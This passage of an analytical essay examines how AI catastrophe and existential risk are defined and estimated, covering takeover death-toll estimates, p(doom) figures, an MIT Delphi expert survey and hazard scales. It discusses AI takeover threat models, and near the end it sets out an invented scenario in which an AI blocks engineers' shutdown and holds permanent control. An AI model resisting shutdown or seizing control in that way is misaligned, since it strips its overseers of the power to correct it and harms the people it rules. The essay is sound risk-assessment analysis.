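The chance of extinction comes to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share is

25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

The least secure number is the 85% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. One reader of the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85%, a small motive would save people from industrial growth in about one in ten takeovers, rather than seven in ten.

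Another critic questioned the step from caring slightly about humans to giving up a little for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI system might likewise prefer a world with humans, other things being equal, and still prefer an extra galaxy to humans. Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, which people often show. Few would kill a planet of aliens to gain slightly more territory. The clarification is fair, but it makes the 85% harder to defend, because merely preferring a world with humans is no longer enough to qualify.

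In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. He argues that people would fight back rather than watch the oceans boil, and would either stop the AI early or lose the hospitals, armies and power grids that protect everyone else. He compares this with airliner accidents, which rarely kill about half the passengers. His figures imply that 89% of people die if AI takes over.

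Levin's argument is stronger against a prediction that half of humanity dies than against Greenblatt's estimate, which is an average. An average of 50% could come from an even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying. Levin and Greenblatt disagree about how likely the deadly cases are. But if the middle cases are rare, as Levin argues, it hardly matters whether a survey question sets its threshold at 10% of humanity or at extinction. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it killing everyone.

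Greenblatt's figure for deaths during the takeover itself may also be too low. He relies partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. As several critics pointed out, people who seize a country generally want subjects to rule and workers to tax, but an AI system with enough robots would need neither.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought human survival through trade with aliens was too exotic to mention when explaining the basic danger. But he agreed with Greenblatt that a takeover would permanently ruin the future, even if some humans lived on like zoo animals. Greenblatt therefore thinks moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do. That is reasonable for someone who measures catastrophe by lost potential, but if the measure is deaths among people alive today, a rise in the death toll from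 25% to 90% makes a takeover 3.6 times as bad.

### Low "p(doom)" and high existential risk

People in AI often give their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Grey and Segerie list figures from below 0.01% for the researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

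In 2023, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die in that ten-year period at 20%, including 11% from takeover. A journalist could accurately report any of these four figures as his "p(doom)", depending on the definition.

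Even estimates that refer to extinction may not be comparable. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects three recent ones in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation of AI or coordinated slowdown. One person could consistently hold all three views if they thought regulation or a slowdown likely.

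Vladimir Nesov, in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), argues that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with an existential risk of 90–98%. In his example, AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. Many people wouldn't call that doom, since everyone might live well, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes it because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential.

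Nesov suspects that some people state a low p(doom), which is easier to defend, and let listeners assume that the remaining probability is for good futures. He cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0–10%. If Mann meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense, his estimate is unusually optimistic, because it allows at most a 10% chance of any permanent loss of control. But he may have meant only extinction or something close to it.

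Several readers objected that "existential" should refer to existence, as it does when people call a war existential for a country. Nesov answered that "extinction" already covers that case. A better objection was that AI systems kind enough to leave humans a whole solar system might also do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. Bostrom's definition counts what such successors achieve, so in that case much of the potential would survive.

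Readers also disagreed about how much of humanity's potential must be lost for the loss to be drastic. One counted only losses above 99.999%, reasoning that even 1% of that potential would be an astonishingly good future. By that standard, keeping only a single star would be a catastrophe, but keeping one galaxy in a thousand would not. Both would be catastrophes under the 90% threshold that Greaves suggests.

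Nesov is right that the two numbers can both be true, but only under some assumptions about value. Someone might give a 20% chance to extinction, 75% to survival with only the Solar System, and 5% to humans keeping control. If value depends on resources and the AI systems waste theirs, existential risk is 95%. If there is an even chance that the AI systems use the stars well, it falls to 57.5%. If a long and comfortable life around one star is most of what matters, it is 20%, the same as p(doom).

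Nesov recommends dropping the word "doom" and stating the chance of permanent disempowerment separately. In *Levels of Doom* he adds that people who argue about extinction often talk past those who expect humans to survive but be disempowered. A sceptic may have a good argument that AI would leave some people alive but no answer to the argument that it would take control.

### One forecaster, seven answers

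Imagine a forecaster who has settled beliefs about this century. Exactly one of five AI-caused outcomes may happen, or none of them:

- a single AI-aided attack kills 500 people: 30%
- an AI-aided pandemic kills 5% of humanity, and civilization fully recovers: 4%
- people gradually hand control to AI systems and can never take it back, with no deaths and little of the future's value left: 10%
- AI kills every human but leaves other life intact: 3%
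- AI destroys all life on Earth: 1%

The remaining 52% is the probability that none of these outcomes occurs. In this example, the attack does less than $1 billion of damage, the handover damages no property, and each of the deadly outcomes results from one incident of a kind listed in California's law. The forecaster then reports the following risks.

| Definition | Outcomes that count | Reported risk |
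|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: more than 50 casualties | attack, pandemic, extinction, end of all life | 38% |
| OpenAI's "severe harm": thousands of casualties | pandemic, extinction, end of all life | 8% |
| Global catastrophe: 10 million deaths | pandemic, extinction, end of all life | 8% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | extinction, end of all life | 4% |
| Human extinction | extinction, end of all life | 4% |
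| End of all life | end of all life | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | handover, extinction, end of all life | 14% |

The forecaster's answers range from 1% to 38% depending on the definition, even though the underlying beliefs are the same. Existential catastrophe is more likely than a global catastrophe with 10 million deaths, despite being the graver term, because it includes the bloodless handover to AI. If the new AI rulers were good enough to preserve most of the future's value, the figure for existential catastrophe would fall from 14% to 4%, and the other six would stay the same.

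A policy can also look useful or useless depending on the definition. Better policing that halved the chance of the attack would lower only the California figure in the table, from 38% to 23%. A treaty that halved the chance of the handover would cut existential risk from 14% to 9%, but a government that tracked only deaths would see no benefit.

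## Can experts settle severity by consensus?

Estimates of AI risk would be easier to compare if experts agreed on how bad each outcome would be. Researchers usually seek such agreement with the Delphi method, a multi-round survey in which experts give judgements, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early test of the Delphi method in 1963. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody could check whether the final answers were right, so the test showed only that the method can bring experts' answers closer together.

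A Delphi study normally goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions, including any definitions.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone the group's answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change what they said.
5. After a planned number of rounds, or once the answers settle, the organisers report where the panel agrees.

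Anonymity should make it easier for experts to disagree with somebody famous. Some disagreements come from experts reading a question differently, and sharing reasons lets them correct that in the next round.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to apply the method to AI risks. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of respondents per result ranges from 34 to 163.

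For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

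The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Three of these serve as examples here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most slight irregularities |
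| Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

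Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the figure was lower for every risk, but still above 10% for five and at least 5% for all 24. These are the results for the risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
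|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The other risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The environmental figure comes from the smallest group of experts.

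The study included no question about the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, and readers can't work it out from the table. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But one event could count under several headings. A cyberattack by an AI system that had dangerous capabilities and was released too early because of competition would count under three. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure.

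### How far the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues report how much the experts agreed at the end, but not how far their answers moved between rounds. In the published comments, one expert raised their vulnerability rating for schools and universities from minimal to high after reading other people's reasons. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

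The design also makes it hard to tell whether experts who kept their answers had reconsidered them or were short of time, because the later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. Another 58 people didn't complete all three rounds. If dissenters were more likely to leave, agreement would have grown without anybody changing their mind.

The study did set a rule for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match the median exactly (the supplement says 50%). There was consensus in 81% of cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

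This contrast may be partly due to arithmetic. Because 5 is the highest possible answer, a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose exactly 5, which nearly meets the requirement about matching the median. When the median is 3, answers can spread out on both sides of it, so fewer than half the panel may have chosen 3.

For severity there was no consensus rule at all, since experts gave a spread of probabilities instead of one rating. Saeri and colleagues say that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the catastrophic level is. The published intervals don't show this directly. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but that is a measure of how precisely the study estimated the panel's average. The disagreement between experts can be worked out roughly from the interval's width and the number of experts:

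standard deviation ≈ (9.5 ÷ 3.92) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

This assumes that all 120 people who claimed expertise in the subject answered. With 80 answers, the spread would be about 22 points. Since no answer can be below 0%, a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means many experts were well below the average and some were far above it. The figures would fit, for instance, a panel in which four-fifths said 8% and the rest said 75%. Hardly anyone on such a panel would think the chance was about 21%.

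The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. When all of them chose up to three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If each expert had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them on average.

### From a fraud bill to the end of humanity

A more basic problem is that the researchers, not the 272 experts, wrote the severity scale. They adapted it from two existing frameworks and tested it on six people. The testers found the $10 billion lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss too low, partly because cybercrime already costs more than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The experts then used the scale to judge likelihood. Saeri and colleagues suggest that agreeing on a scale would need a separate Delphi study.

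Their top level is extremely broad. It starts at a million deaths and includes the death of all eight billion people, an 8,000-fold range. An outcome can also reach it with no deaths, through lost money, lost privacy or the collapse of democracy. Experts' comments show how differently they used it:

- One wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale says $100 billion, so this expert had apparently spread the figure over five years. On that reading, a steady stream of ordinary fraud is a catastrophe.
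- Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future that was going well.
- A third described an AI system that creates a virus in a laboratory while trying to solve a human problem, after which the virus leaks and kills humanity.

Two experts can give the same answer even though one expects large losses from fraud and the other expects mass death. Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment can hide disagreement in the same way.

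The experts also differed in what they counted. One treated the collapse in value of AI start-ups as a severe financial loss, though California's law excludes such losses. Another asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, a biased medical test might cause a hundred deaths a year and still be better than the test it replaced.

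Average severity scores can also hide large differences in expected harm. Moving from "substantial" to "severe" adds one point, as does moving from "severe" to "catastrophic", but the increases in harm aren't equal. Suppose one expert is certain that a disaster will be severe and kill 100,000 people, while another sees an even chance of 50 deaths or 10 million. Both have an average severity of 4, but the second expects about 50 times as many deaths. This is probably why false information scored almost as high as dangerous capabilities, even though experts thought it much less likely to be catastrophic.

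Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the descriptions at each level may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also had no column for animals or AI systems. The researchers told experts to rate the risk that AI systems suffer by adapting the human rights column, and they warn against taking the low ratings to mean that the issue is unimportant.

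Asking experts to rate ten kinds of harm separately for each of 24 risks in two scenarios would have required 480 sets of probabilities, and few volunteers would have finished. But one extra question per risk, asking which harm the expert mainly had in mind, would have removed a lot of the ambiguity.

Without that information, it is easy to overstate the result. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" of an "international catastrophe". It gives the definition in the next sentence, but few readers would realize that losses from five years of scams could count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That argument is persuasive if the outcome is a million deaths, but less so if it is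 $100 billion of losses spread across the world economy, some of which people would have suffered anyway.

### Scales for asteroids and nuclear accidents

Experts on other hazards have agreed on scales, so agreement may be possible here too. In the late 1990s, astronomers caused alarm by announcing possible asteroid collisions that later observations ruled out. The European Space Agency describes "media hysteria" after a suggestion that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might strike in 2028. According to The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, MIT planetary scientist Richard Binzel had been proposing a numerical rating system for years with little success. He presented a new version at a workshop in Turin in June 1999, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it that year as the Torino scale.

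The Torino scale for asteroid and comet impacts runs from 0 to 10 and combines the likelihood of a collision with its consequences. As NASA describes the levels, a certain impact that would cause only local destruction gets an 8, while a serious but uncertain threat of a global catastrophe gets a 6. Because the scale measures risk and not severity alone, a higher number doesn't always mean a worse outcome.

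Critics complained that the asteroid scale's original wording frightened people. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, astronomers around the world discussed changes for nearly a year and published new wording in 2004. The description of objects at levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", but the calculations stayed the same. In December 2004, an asteroid reached level 4, the highest rating up to then, with a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. Further tracking soon lowered its rating to level 1.

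Astronomers can settle such questions because they can measure an asteroid's orbit and estimate the energy of its impact. Even so, *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, a news report, mentions critics who think asteroid risks are too remote, complex and variable for simple numbers and colours. The same complaint applies more strongly to AI, since no measurement can show whether people will still control their governments in 2060.

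The nuclear industry's scale is closer to a true measure of severity, because officials use it to rate events that have already happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created it in 1990, after the Chernobyl accident, according to IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2010). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and how far the plant's layers of protection failed, then give it the highest level it reaches on any of these.

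More than 60 countries have supported the scale through national officers who meet every two years, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The scale first covered power plants and has since expanded to include transport and other uses of radioactive material. World Nuclear News' *Event scale revised for further clarity* reports that a 2008 revision drew on comments from 25 of the 63 member countries.

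The nuclear scale's top level also covers accidents of different sizes. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident are both rated 7, although Japanese regulators estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. The scale measures radiation and safety failures, so deaths caused by the Fukushima evacuation don't affect the rating. Experts could agree on the scale partly because they left such harms out.

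Only one proposal tries to do the same for threats to humanity as a whole. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) suggest a scale of six colours, from white to purple, modelled on the Torino scale. The colour depends mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years, but users can adjust it for other aspects of severity. An extension covers smaller catastrophes and the collapse of civilization. They argue that numerical probabilities are ambiguous for existential risks and that a colour communicates relative importance better.

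Expressing an estimate as a colour doesn't make it more certain, though a colour may well be easier to remember than a probability. The colour also conveys little about severity, since the main rating takes extinction as the outcome and varies its likelihood. Rating a comfortable permanent dictatorship would require one of the adjustments, and two people could disagree about how large it should be.

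| Scale | Who wrote or adopted it | What mainly determines the rating | When people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | International Astronomical Union | chance of a collision and the damage it would do | before an event |
| Nuclear event scale | two intergovernmental agencies | effects of radiation and failures of protection | after an event |
| Six colours | two researchers | chance of extinction within a century | before an event |
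| MIT severity scale | the study's research team | any of ten kinds of harm | before an event |

### One style of argument

Landry, the critic of general AI, is wary of agreement among experts. His list of biases, introduced in *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, includes private gain but is mostly about ordinary habits of thought. Several entries concern groups:

- In an availability cascade, experts repeat a claim to one another until it seems more plausible than the evidence justifies.
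- The bandwagon effect is the tendency to believe what many others believe. Landry applies it to the wider public, and worries that nobody can then tell how many people have checked a claim and how many are quoting someone else.
- The illusion of truth makes a familiar statement easier to believe than an unfamiliar one.

He adds that nearly all published risk assessments use the same form of argument, so one flaw in it can invalidate most of the literature. He compares this to a monoculture, where one disease can kill the whole crop.

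A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If n experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With 120 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Adding more people who have read the same papers would barely help.

A Delphi study could make shared errors worse, because it shows everyone the group's answers. Participants can see the majority view even though the answers are anonymous. The MIT study also gave participants AI-generated summaries of the comments alongside the originals, so busy experts may have relied on the summaries and been misled by any errors in them.

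Still, Landry lists ways experts could go wrong but gives no evidence that these experts did. Group pressure also seems weaker than he fears, at least when organisers recruit people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried experts were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. The MIT panel's members also used different kinds of argument, reasoning from drone casualties, fraud statistics, electricity use and the history of the car industry. But they all used the same list of risks and the same severity scale, so a flaw in the scale would affect every answer.

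### Who chooses the definitions

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the choice of definitions central to *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the most influential way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach", and object that it rests on moral views most people don't share. They think researchers should separate the factual study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethical question of how bad it would be. They also want a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy advice.

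Part of their concern is money. They calculated that by December 2021 a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. A funder with that much influence can shape a field's conclusions without dictating them, by supporting people who already define the problem as it does.

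The MIT study is a useful test of this worry. Its severity scale draws on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had received $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Yet most of the scale covers discrimination, privacy, money and democracy. Only one of its fifty boxes mentions a threat to humanity's existence, and none measures the loss of a possible future in space. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, didn't influence the data or their interpretation.

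The makeup of the panel is a better target for criticism. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe. Two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Organisers could fix some of this by recruiting more widely and reporting results for each region. But a wider panel using the same scale would still have no say in what "catastrophic" meant.

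The usual reply to demands for democracy, that severity is a technical matter, is partly true. An epidemiologist can estimate the toll of a new virus far better than a random citizen, and a vote won't change the answer. But an epidemiologist has no special knowledge of whether a million deaths are worse than a permanent surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that disagreement over who is vulnerable is mostly about facts, while disagreement over who is responsible is mostly about values. Judging severity involves both facts and values, and a single panel of specialists is suited only to the factual part.

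Public deliberation could help with the other half. In a citizens' assembly, for example, a randomly chosen group hears evidence, questions experts and discusses what matters before voting. This approach has some precedent in AI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on an "alignment assembly".

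An assembly would have its own weaknesses. Schubert's British participants answered quite differently when reminded of the long-term consequences of extinction, so whoever writes the briefing can probably change the result considerably. Future generations and other species can't attend, so somebody would have to speak for them. These are reasons to publish the briefing and try more than one version, but they don't give AI specialists any better claim to decide what matters to everybody else.

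### Rating one scenario four times

A better procedure would ask experts about each type of harm separately, and about its severity before its likelihood. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites an existing framework that lists type, severity, scope and reversibility as separate dimensions of harm.

In an invented scenario, an AI system runs the electricity and food supply of several continents. When engineers try to shut it down, it blocks them, and a six-week blackout kills at least two million people. Afterwards it keeps everyone else fed and safe, but no government can overrule it. It also turns large areas of forest and grassland into power stations.

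The organisers tell ten panellists to assume that all this has happened, so that nobody marks the scenario down for being unlikely. The panellists then estimate:

- the total number of deaths
- the share of the world's natural ecosystems that collapse
- how much power people have lost over their own future, from 0 (none) to 10 (all)
- the chance that people regain control within a century

The experts answer privately and give reasons. In the next round, they see every answer and reason, then answer again on a blank form. These are the invented results.

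| Question | First-round range | Final range | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2–40 million | 2–5 million | 2.8 million |
| Ecosystems that collapse | 2–60% | 5–30% | 12.5% |
| Power lost | 2–10 | 2–10 | 5.8 |
| Chance of regaining control | 1–95% | 1–90% | 42% |

The estimates of deaths converge because the disagreement came from one panellist's assumption that the blackout lasted a year. The Delphi method handles this kind of disagreement well.

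The ratings for lost power don't converge. The final answers are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, so the average of 5.8 doesn't represent anyone's opinion. The five low raters explain that people still choose their work, their religion and their mayors. The five high raters think those freedoms are worth little if a machine can take them away. More rounds probably wouldn't help, so the organisers should report the two groups and their reasons.

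The disagreement about regaining control is mostly factual. If some panellists assumed that the system also controls the world's armies, the organisers should split the scenario into two versions and ask again.

Anyone can then apply their own definition. The scenario easily passes California's threshold of 50 casualties and reaches the MIT scale's top level on deaths alone, but it falls short of the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on the last two rows. For someone who thinks a future under the machine is worth nothing and defines an existential catastrophe as losing more than half the future's expected value, the scenario qualifies if the chance of regaining control is below 50%. With final answers of 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, half the panel would call it an existential catastrophe by that definition.

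The panel shouldn't add the four rows into one score. This scenario involves less than a hundredth of the deaths in a pandemic that kills 400 million people and is followed by full recovery, but a much greater loss of power. Which is worse depends on how much weight each row gets. A citizens' assembly could choose the weights, and the organisers could publish its ranking beside the rankings that other weights would produce.
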